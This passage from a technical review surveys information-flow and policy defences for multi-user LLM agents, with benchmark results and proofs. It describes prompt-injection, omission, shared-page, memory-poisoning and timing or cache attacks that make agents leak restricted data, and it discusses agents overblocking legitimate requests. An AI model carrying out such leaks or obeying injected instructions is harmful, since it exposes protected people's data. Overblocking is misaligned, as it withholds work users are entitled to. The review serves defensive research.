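SPA stores each result with its labels so that later requests can use it. The planning model receives only a description of each stored result, such as "deadlines from the restructuring plan", and the plan can load the result when it runs. If Carol's request produced the result, a later plan that tried to use it in a message to Bob would fail the check.

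Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version of it that spreads each task over several requests. Both tests had one user facing an attacker. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4 nano.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| Single request | On | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5 | 0.3 |
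| Several requests | On | 35.3 | 0.2 |

Even without the label checks, planning before reading stopped almost every attack, because instructions hidden in a document can't change a plan the model has already written. Turning the checks on prevented four more attacks out of 949 in the single-request test but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. Most rejected plans would have used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data, such as paying a bill using an account number from an email.

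The comparison probably understates the value of the checks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that this attack hardly tests the case where harmful data stays in memory until a later request. It also doesn't cover curious colleagues. Bob could learn about the plan without planting any instructions, and the checks on readers would then matter even if the checks on trust did not.

### APPA: what to do after a block

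Some tasks require the agent to read before it decides what to do. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how such an agent can continue after a label blocks it. Each label combines a reader set with a trust level.

APPA checks each tool call against the label that the context would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in one operation. In one test workflow, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. Nothing in the context forbids the email before the call, so a check of the current label would allow it. APPA also counts the ledger's label, so it blocks the call before the tool reads anything. It also requires the agent to explicitly accept any call that would narrow its label. The assistant would therefore know before opening the plan that it could no longer write to Bob afterward.

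Once the assistant has opened the plan, reading more sources can't unblock a message to Bob. Each new source replaces the current reader set R with R ∩ R′, where R′ is the new source's reader set, and if Bob isn't in R, he isn't in the intersection either. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this and describe ways to clear such a block. One is for someone with the necessary authority to approve the exact message. The approval covers only that message, doesn't change the label of the context, and can't exceed limits the company has set in advance. So Alice couldn't approve a message to Bob about the plan unless the company had given her that power.

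Alternatively, a trusted program can produce a safer version of the data, for example by removing names. APPA also lets companies use tools that don't label their results. It marks such results as unknown and looks for a label only when a later check needs one. If no approved method supplies a label, APPA blocks the action.

The agent can also avoid the restriction by reading the plan in a branch that starts as a copy of the conversation. The branch takes on the plan's label, while the original conversation keeps its own. The branch returns one of a fixed set of answers and then ends. The answer stays restricted, so forwarding it to Bob would require separate approval. If the original conversation's model sees the answer, it could still influence what the model writes to Bob, but the fixed set limits how much can leak this way. Kravchenko and colleagues describe their guarantee as authorised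 and audited release, not general noninterference.

The paper reports task success between 64.2% and 91% and no successful attack in 1,320 runs with APPA. If those runs were independent draws from the attacks a company will face, the true attack success rate could still be up to about 0.2% at 95% confidence. The reader sets can name several principals, but the paper's threat model covers a language model that makes mistakes or is misled by hostile content, not a colleague who draws conclusions from permitted messages.

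### Rules about the history of a run

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph. A link between two points means the earlier event may have influenced the later one. Before the agent acts, FORGE evaluates the company's rules on this graph. The rules are written in Datalog, a language originally developed for database queries. Evaluation always ends with a definite answer, and a rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it.

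The paper's main example blocks an external message if it depends on both untrusted and sensitive data. The same kind of rule can express the reader-set check for any number of principals:

```
Uses(e, d) :- Reads(e, d).
Uses(e, d) :- DependsOn(e, f), Uses(f, d).
Deny(a)    :- SendsTo(a, p), Uses(a, d), not MayRead(p, d).
```

The first two lines find every document that may have influenced an event, directly or through a chain of earlier events. The last line denies a message if any recipient is not allowed to read one of those documents. Because the graph can include several agents, the rules also apply when Carol's assistant reads the plan and passes a remark to Bob's assistant, provided that the system records both actions.

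Unlike a single label for the whole system, a graph can keep unrelated conversations apart, but it doesn't remove the restriction within one conversation. By Palumbo and colleagues' definition, everything an agent did earlier may have influenced what it does next, so the message about the meeting room still depends on the plan. Rules can also require approvals or a particular order of steps. The result holds only if the system intercepts every action, records dependencies correctly and has the right policy.

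Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded about as rarely as with information-flow control, while the agent completed substantially more tasks. That benchmark has one user and an attacker. Their other case studies include customer service and authorisation among several agents. In all the case studies, the aim is to stop unauthorised actions, including sending secrets out, but not to limit what a principal could infer from authorised actions.

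An earlier version of the paper, *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (February 2026), reported that compliance on customer-service tasks rose from 48% to 93%, with no violations in monitored runs. If both figures are right, the remaining 7% can't be violations the monitor detected. They might be tasks the agent failed to complete after the monitor blocked an action, or breaches of rules missing from the formal policy. These possibilities have very different consequences for secrecy, so 93% compliance doesn't imply a leak rate of 7%.

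### FlowSeal: when a language model approves the release

The systems described so far compare labels or apply rules regardless of what a message means, so they will block the harmless message about the room unless the company has arranged a way around the restriction. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to tell harmless messages from harmful ones.

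The first three attacks contain no hidden instructions. In one, the attacker invites the agent to fill in its section of a shared page, and the agent treats this as ordinary teamwork. In another, the attacker asks for a reply that says only "completed" but puts a request for the details on a shared page. In the third, the attacker gives the agent a list of true and false statements about someone and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing confidential, but only the true statements remain. Bob could do the same with a list of jobs that the plan might cut.

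Shim and colleagues tried these attacks on an agent whose prompt told it to verify identities and obtain consent before sharing anything. The agent leaked 44% to 76% of the protected items, compared with at most 3% under the older attacks that the prompt was designed to resist.

The paper's defence, FlowSeal, uses ordinary code to intercept every outgoing tool call. It allows messages to recipients the data's owner trusts and blocks those to blacklisted recipients. For any other recipient, it gives the protected records and the proposed message to a separate language model, which must answer either "safe" or "blocked". According to the paper's confidentiality theorem, nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless this checker wrongly answers "safe".

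The exception covers most of the important cases. FlowSeal marks all protected records as relevant from the start, so its labels require the checker to examine almost every message to an unknown recipient and decide whether it goes out. The proof shows that an agent can't skip this check, but it doesn't limit how often the checker is wrong.

Shim and colleagues argue that the checker's task is easier than open-ended reasoning about privacy because it has only two inputs and makes a yes-or-no decision. They add that the checker doesn't see the attacker's conversation, and that the attacker can't prevent the program from calling it. The checker also has the protected records, so it can look for paraphrases that a search for fixed patterns would miss. These features make errors less likely, but an attacker can still influence the proposed message, which is one of the checker's two inputs. Shim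 and colleagues identify paraphrase as the checker's main failure and say that someone might split a fact over several messages that each look harmless.

When tested against all eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items, depending on the attack. The rate was 0.5% for the shared page, 2.3% for the omission attack and 2.2% for the attack that used two channels. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the omission attack obtained 34.7% of the items from an agent with another defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

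Shim and colleagues also replaced the checker with fixed answers to see how much the outcomes depended on it. The table shows the results for the shared-page attack and for harmless tasks.

| Version of FlowSeal | Items leaked (%) | Harmless tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5 | 72.4 |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9 | 79.4 |
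| No interception of tool calls | 28.4 | 81.2 |

With a checker that approves everything, the system leaked nearly as much as with no interception. It completed no tasks when the checker blocked everything, because the simulated owners never answered requests for consent. So in these tests the system relied almost entirely on the language model to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. The 1.3% in the second row is odd, since the theorem predicts no leaks there. The language model that scored the runs may have made mistakes, or some of the information may not have been registered as protected. In one failed run elsewhere in the paper, an unregistered health detail leaked.

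The experiments had one person whose data needed protection and one recipient trying to get it, not several principals with different rights. FlowSeal's formal model has only three levels, for the owner, the agent and everyone else. Each record also has a list of authorised readers, which a company could use for several principals, but the theorem doesn't cover that case. In Fides, ordinary code compares the labels before each tool call, so Shim and colleagues are wrong to claim that it leaves enforcement to its language model.

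### Harness-MU: a separate context for each user

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) tests a system with several users who have different rights, using the benchmark by Yang and colleagues described earlier.

Before any language model runs, a program looks up which protected items each user is allowed to know. Another component decides whose instructions take priority and whether to grant or refuse each request. A separate copy of the model then answers each user. Its context contains that user's instructions and the shared material, but not the other users' conversations. A final check searches each answer for protected strings the user is not allowed to receive and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal if it finds one.

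With separate contexts, restrictions that build up in Alice's conversation don't affect Bob's. The assistant can read the plan for Carol in her context while it answers Bob from the project file in his. As long as the plan stays out of Bob's context and the shared material, the model writing to him cannot leak it, however he words his request.

Fan and colleagues report that Harness-MU preserved privacy under all the attacks with all four models they tried, and raised the utility score for authorised users by 0.28 to 0.39 on a 0-to-1 scale. This is the most direct evidence here on the shared company assistant, and it shows that stricter protection need not make the assistant less helpful to authorised users.

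The perfect privacy result partly reflects how the benchmark counts leaks. Harness-MU's final check removes the same kind of text that the benchmark searches for, and neither would detect the advice about Bob's handover notes. Separate contexts also don't help when the assistant has to use the plan in something Bob will see, as when Carol asks it to update the project file. This case needs labels on the file or a rule for partial release.

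### Testing both sides of a permission

To catch an assistant that overblocks (avoids leaks by refusing too much), a company can make the same request twice, once for someone with permission and once for someone without. For example, Carol, who may see the restructuring plan, and Bob, who may not, might each ask what the plan means for the spring schedule. The assistant passes only if it answers Carol and gives Bob nothing from the plan.

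Shim and colleagues ran a similar test. They rewrote their attack scenarios as legitimate requests and had the data owner consent whenever the agent asked, so sharing the records became the correct outcome.

| Defence | Authorised items shared (%) |
|---|---|
| Three prompts with consent rules | 61.0 to 66.6 |
| Filter on outgoing messages | 85.6 |
| FlowSeal | 32.7 |

FlowSeal failed to share about two thirds of what it should have shared. Shim and colleagues attribute this to the agent's reluctance to ask for consent. The 72.4% success rate on harmless tasks didn't reveal the problem, because those tasks never required protected information. If a company paired each request that should have been granted with its original attack, FlowSeal would protect the data in nearly every pair but handle both requests correctly in at most about a third.

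Pairs can also measure how far one restricted file affects later work. Bob asks the assistant for his project deadlines, then asks again after it has read the plan on Carol's behalf. He has permission both times and should get the same answer. A system that keeps a single label for a shared context would refuse the second request, whereas one with separate contexts should answer it. The company could also check for leaks by repeating the second request with a different version of the plan, as in the earlier twin-world test.

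## What has been proved about whole agent systems, and what do the proofs assume?

Paired tests cover only the requests someone tries, and most of the proofs described so far cover only one component, such as Agenra's check on tool calls. Garby and colleagues aimed to cover everything that runs around the language model, including the loop that calls it and the code it writes. They designed a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, and proved that every program written in it satisfies a form of noninterference. They presented the work in February 2026 and revised it in July, and the account below follows the July version.

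### An agent as a program

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which programs consist of functions applied to values. It adds a current conversation, which is a list of messages that serves as the model's context window, and four operations that act on this conversation.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Send | Adds a message to the conversation |
| Receive | Gets the model's reply, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code |
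| Fork | Runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original |
| Clear | Empties the conversation |

A reply may be a simple value, such as a number, or a new function that the program uses. Generated code therefore follows the same rules as code written by a person.

Every value carries a label, and the conversation's label combines the labels of all the messages sent to it. The model's reply takes the conversation's label, and so does everything computed by code in the reply. The interpreter that runs LLMbda code also keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current step. So if a program does something only when the restructuring plan cuts Bob's job, the result carries the plan's label even if it contains no text from the plan.

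Suppose Carol wants a summary of the plan. The program can fork the conversation, clear the copy, add the plan and ask for a summary. The summary carries the plan's label, but the original conversation keeps its own label because the plan was never added to it. CaMeL and Fides build this kind of isolation into their designs, whereas an LLMbda programmer can create it wherever a task needs it.

Actions that a program does not take are harder to track. Suppose a public conversation contains the statement "x is false", and the program adds "x is true" only if a secret is true. If the secret is false, the program adds nothing, so the conversation stays public and its contents reveal the secret. LLMbda prevents this by blocking a message when the decision to add it depends on data more restricted than the conversation. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL lacks such a check for variables. CaMeL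 raises a variable's label only if the program takes the branch that changes the variable, so a variable marked public can end up equal to a secret.

### The theorem

Let *s* be everything a program starts with, including its code, its data and the conversation. Write s ~ₘ s′ if s and s′ differ only in parts that an observer at level *m* may not see. Let Dₘ(s) give the probability of each final result as this observer sees it. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, because a program may run forever or the interpreter may stop it for breaking a rule.

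Probabilistic noninterference, defined earlier, would require Dₘ(s) = Dₘ(s′). The LLMbda theorem requires only that the two be compatible, which means that some ω satisfies

Dₘ(s)(v) ≤ ω(v) and Dₘ(s′)(v) ≤ ω(v) for every result v, with Σ ω(v) ≤ 1.

The theorem states that for every program and every level *m*,

if s ~ₘ s′, then Dₘ(s) and Dₘ(s′) are compatible.

Intuitively, the two sets of probabilities could become equal if more of the unfinished runs had finished. The property is called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference.

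The smallest possible ω assigns each result the larger of its two probabilities, so we only need to check whether these values add up to at most 1. Suppose the assistant suggests projects to Bob with the following probabilities.

| | Short project | Long project | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan cuts Bob's job | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The plan keeps it | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The larger value for each of the two projects is 0.5, so they add up to 1 and the theorem allows this behaviour. The theorem rules out the assistant from the earlier example, which always answered and suggested a short project with probability 0.6 or 0.5, because the larger values there are 0.6 and 0.5, which add up to 1.1. If a program always finishes, the theorem requires the probabilities to be exactly equal.

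Garby and colleagues also prove that the total variation distance between the answers is at most the average of the two probabilities of getting no answer. In the table, the distance and the average are both 0.15. This distance leaves out what Bob can learn from silence, and it rises to 0.2 if he notices when no answer comes. More generally, if the two probabilities of no answer are *a* and *b*, compatibility implies that the distributions overlap by at least 1 − a − b on the answers and by the smaller of *a* and *b* on silence, so the full distance is at most the larger of *a* and *b*.

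This limit is useful when the program nearly always answers. For the assistant in the earlier example that hangs only when Bob is on the list of jobs to cut, the limit is 1, which is no restriction.

### Why it holds

The proof uses a second, imaginary interpreter. As soon as a computation's label becomes one that Bob may not see, this interpreter skips the computation and inserts an empty placeholder. Garby and colleagues prove three facts about it:

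1. It produces each result that Bob can see at least as often as the real interpreter does, because the real one might get stuck in a part that it skips.
2. It gives the same probabilities for both versions of the plan, because it never uses the plan.
3. Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

Its distribution therefore serves as the required ω for both versions.

None of these steps depends on what the language model writes. Even if an attacker controls every word of a reply, the reply keeps the label of its conversation. A program may also mark untrusted data as trusted, which many tasks require. A second theorem shows that marking data this way doesn't weaken the secrecy guarantee, provided that the labels keep trust and secrecy separate.

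Lean checked these proofs. The interpreter is also written in Lean, so the theorems apply to the program that calls the model, not a separate description of it. Another theorem shows that the interpreter's results have the probabilities used in the definition, provided that each model reply is an independent draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation. The proofs don't cover the code that sends each request over the network.

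### The banking test

To test whether such a strict language is usable, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent, RANDORI, in it and ran the agent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with nine attacks on each. They repeated everything three times.

RANDORI writes a program for the task and tests it on invented bank data, correcting it if it fails. RANDORI then writes a final version and runs it once on the real data. Errors in the practice runs can't reveal anything about the real account, so RANDORI avoids the leak that repeated attempts cause in CaMeL. But the agent can't correct a program that fails on the real data.

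The table shows the results with the model MiMo-v2.5. "Endorsement" means that the agent's program may mark untrusted data as trusted.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANDORI | 64.6 | 59.5 | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI without endorsement | 54.2 | 56.2 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 70.8 | 72.2 | 4 of 382 |
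| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5 | 41.5 | 0 of 357 |

Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on RANDORI with endorsement succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had changed the file. Labels can't distinguish an honest bill from a forged one stored in the same place.

RANDORI's advantage over CaMeL with policy checks is less clear than it looks in the table. Its rules are deliberately less strict than CaMeL's, and each completion rate without an attack is uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way because there were only 16 tasks. The security results also provide little evidence about the labels. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's program would never contain, so it would fail even without a label check. The test had one user facing an attacker, so it did not measure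 whether Bob could learn Carol's secrets.

### Labels for Alice, Bob and Carol

The theorem holds for any set of labels that can be ordered and combined in the usual way. In the banking test, each label listed the sources of a value and the people allowed to read it. The tool for sending money required the recipient to be among the permitted readers of the amount, subject and date. LLMbda therefore already supports reader sets, and the theorem covers them.

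Garby and colleagues do not apply the theorem to several mutually restricted principals, but it can be applied to them by choosing suitable levels. If Bob's level is the reader set {Bob}, with no restriction on sources, an observer at this level sees exactly the values whose reader sets include Bob. By the theorem, changing the restructuring plan, whose readers are Alice and Carol, can then affect what Bob sees only by changing whether the program finishes. At the level {Carol}, the same is true of the salary file and what Carol sees.

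Because LLMbda programs make random choices, a guarantee for each principal alone may not cover principals who share what they see. The level {Bob, Dana} covers Bob and Dana together if they have exactly the same permissions, but if their permissions differ, no ordinary reader set describes their combined view. The company could then add a new principal, "Bob and Dana", to the reader set of everything that either may read, and apply the theorem at that principal's level. Ten people form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the company would have to choose which groups to cover.

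### When the model chooses what the code sends

LLMbda protects the plan by treating anything written while the plan is in the conversation as possibly dependent on it. A company might instead hope to prove that a particular message doesn't depend on the plan. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains when this is possible.

Suppose a piece of code sends the output F(v, s), where *v* is the input it receives from the agent and *s* is a secret. The output's probabilities are the same for two secrets *s* and *s′* if

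- F(v, s) = F(v, s′) for every input v, and
- v has the same probability distribution whether the secret is s or s′.

The first condition concerns only the code, and must cover whether and how often the code sends anything. It can be proved with ordinary software verification methods. The second condition is easy to meet if code also determines the inputs. For example, a program that emails Bob the deadlines from the project file every Friday does the same thing whatever the plan contains, as long as nobody uses the plan to change that file.

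The second condition is the difficult one if the language model writes the message. Li and colleagues describe an email tool whose code sends whatever text the model supplies. One set of instructions tells the model to use a fixed template, and another tells it to copy a password from its context window. The code is identical in both cases and meets the first condition. The second condition requires the model itself to satisfy noninterference, so a proof about the code has to assume the most important part of what the company wants to verify.

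LLMbda doesn't need this assumption. The model's reply can't depend on the plan if the plan is absent from the conversation and didn't affect how the conversation came about. When the plan is present, the program must not send the reply to Bob, even if the reply is harmless. Neither paper proves that a language model can produce a reply unaffected by a secret in its input.

Li and colleagues also built PACE, a system that checks each tool call just before it runs. They prove that PACE can cut the recorded paths from protected data to an unsafe action. They don't claim noninterference, and whether PACE refuses a call can depend on a secret.

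### Proofs about persistent memory

A poisoned note in persistent memory can affect an agent months after a conversation ends. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about this danger in *PerMIT*. As in Fides, the main model works with references to untrusted text, and a second model without tools can read the text itself. The main model sees the text behind a reference only after a person or another language model approves that exact text at a confirmation gate.

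According to the first theorem, every argument of a sensitive tool call is either text the user typed or text that someone approved for that tool. The second compares two runs, ρ and ρ′, with the same user input and random numbers but different untrusted notes. Let DT be the record of everything displayed to the user, including the decisions at the gate, and let Beh be the main model's actions and replies. Then

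if DT(ρ) = DT(ρ′), then Beh(ρ) = Beh(ρ′).

Hidden notes can therefore influence the main model only through something the user could have seen. Lean checked the core of both theorems in the single-user case.

Both theorems concern integrity, meaning whether hostile content can steer the agent, not confidentiality. They do guarantee that unapproved text from outside sources can't leave through a web address or search query. But text that Carol types counts as trusted, so the theorems don't rule out the agent sending it to Bob. An approval covers a text and a tool, but not the call's other arguments. If Carol approves a sentence from the plan for an email to Alice, the agent may later put the same sentence in an email to Bob, as long as Carol has ever typed or approved his address.

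PerMIT also lets users share notes. Once enough users have approved a note for a tool, others can use it without approving it themselves. This may be reasonable for deciding whether a note is safe to follow, but it doesn't establish who may read it. To protect principals from one another, the system would need a set of permitted readers for every note and a new theorem that compares runs with different *restricted* notes.

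### Correct labels and correct names

All these proofs start from labels that someone has to supply. In LLMbda, data without a label counts as public and trusted. If the company's software fails to label the plan, the assistant can send it to Bob without violating the theorem. A safer default is to let nobody read unlabelled data, but this blocks legitimate work until someone adds the labels. Copying labels from existing file permissions avoids that work but also copies any mistakes in them, such as a folder open to the whole company.

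PACE compares the model's text with registered secrets and common encodings of them, to catch protected values that the model repeats without a record of their origin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments, and that short values can cause false alarms. Giving everything the model writes the label of the whole conversation avoids these misses but restricts far more text.

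The names in the labels also have to refer to the right people. In the banking test, an account number identifies the principal, and the theorem doesn't establish that the account belongs to the intended person. A message addressed to Carol is safe only if Carol controls the address. The company should identify users through its login system, not through what they tell the model, and look up the current members of a mailing list before sending to it. These checks add a step to every message, and people outside the company may have no reliable login to check.

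### Outputs that bypass the checks

A label protects information only if every output passes through a check. Garby and colleagues make the tool developer responsible for placing these checks. They also assume that all data sources are inside the LLMbda program. In the banking test, the bank account was a simulated record that the program could read and change. A real email tool might write the message to a log, contact another service or notify someone when a draft changes. Information could leave through any of these routes without being checked. The shared service that linked ChatGPT accounts is an example of such a route.

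PACE refuses any operation its developers have not described, but it can't detect a hidden file read or a second network request inside a described operation. To prevent these, the company can run each tool in an isolated environment whose only connection goes through the checking program. Someone then has to write and maintain a connector for every tool, and some tools won't work because they need direct network access.

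### Differences between the proof and the product

The proof covers LLMbda's interpreter itself, which removes one common source of error. The guarantee still relies on the Lean compiler, the operating system and the software that connects the interpreter to other services. In the banking test, Python code translated the bank data into LLMbda and copied the results back.

The gap between what was proved and what was tested is larger in PACE. Its main guarantees cover a strict version, but all the experiments used a more permissive one that can restore a blocked call if the user's request authorises its effects. In one set of tests, an agent with only the path check completed none of the AgentDyn benchmark's tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. The complete permissive version completed 33.3% because it restored some blocked calls, and the theorem about cutting paths does not cover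 those calls.

One remedy is to deploy exactly what the proof covers. For PACE, the AgentDyn results suggest that this could block most useful work. For LLMbda, the company would have to rewrite its agents in a language that models haven't seen in training and that lacks ordinary error handling. Garby and colleagues identify both limitations of the language as disadvantages for RANDORI.

### Silence and response time

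LLMbda's theorem doesn't limit what Bob can infer from blocked runs, so repeated attempts could reveal a secret bit by bit, as with CaMeL's retry loop. A company can limit his attempts, but the limit also affects honest users whose requests fail. It can also check whole plans in advance, as SPA does, but this rejects some harmless plans.

The theorem also compares only the content of results and doesn't cover when they arrive. An assistant could give Bob the same answer for both versions of the plan but take longer when the plan cuts his job, because it has more text to read. The company could hide the difference by delivering every answer after a fixed delay, but if the slowest answers take a minute, Bob would wait a minute for all of them. With a shorter delay, the slowest answers wouldn't be ready in time, and Bob would see them fail.

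### Shared caches

Many providers speed up their models by storing the results of processing a prompt and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. Response times can then reveal whether someone has recently sent a similar text. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used statistical tests of response times to look for such caches and found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache between users. Some providers changed their systems after being told the results, so the finding may not describe current services.

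Separate caches for each customer prevent leaks between companies, but they don't protect Carol from Bob if both use their employer's account. The company needs a separate cache for each person or reader set to do that. The provider then has to process the same text several times, which makes answers slower and more expensive. Sharing the cache only for text that everyone may read, such as the assistant's general instructions, would keep some of the savings.

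### Service metadata

Encryption hides the words of a reply but usually not the size and timing of the data packets that carry it. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to recognise from packet sizes and timing whether an encrypted conversation was about a chosen sensitive topic. They tested 28 language models, and for many of them the classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines precision and recall. The attack requires seeing the network traffic, so Bob could use it only if he had access to Carol's connection. Adding random padding, sending several words at once and inserting dummy packets each made the classifiers less accurate, but none stopped the leak completely. These defences also use more data or make replies appear less smoothly.

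Bob may see other metadata without watching the network. A shared usage page could show that Carol's assistant processed a long document just before his deadlines changed, or the project file could show when it was last edited. A proof covers these details only if the company includes them in Bob's view. The company could give usage records the same labels as the conversations they describe, but then managers and auditors without access to those conversations could not see the records.

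### Models trained on restricted data

LLMbda's theorem assumes that the model is the same for both versions of the secret. As with the two-copy search described earlier, this assumption fails if the company has fine-tuned the model on the restructuring plan. The plan could then affect a reply to Bob even though it never appears in the conversation, and the reply would not carry the plan's label.

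The company can close this gap by following the earlier rule for fine-tuned models. In LLMbda, it would start every conversation with a label that combines the reader sets of all the sensitive documents in the model's training data. The company would then have to maintain several models or leave the restricted documents out of training. It would also have to ask its provider whether conversations with the assistant are used to train later models, since the label isn't carried into that training and the proof doesn't cover it.
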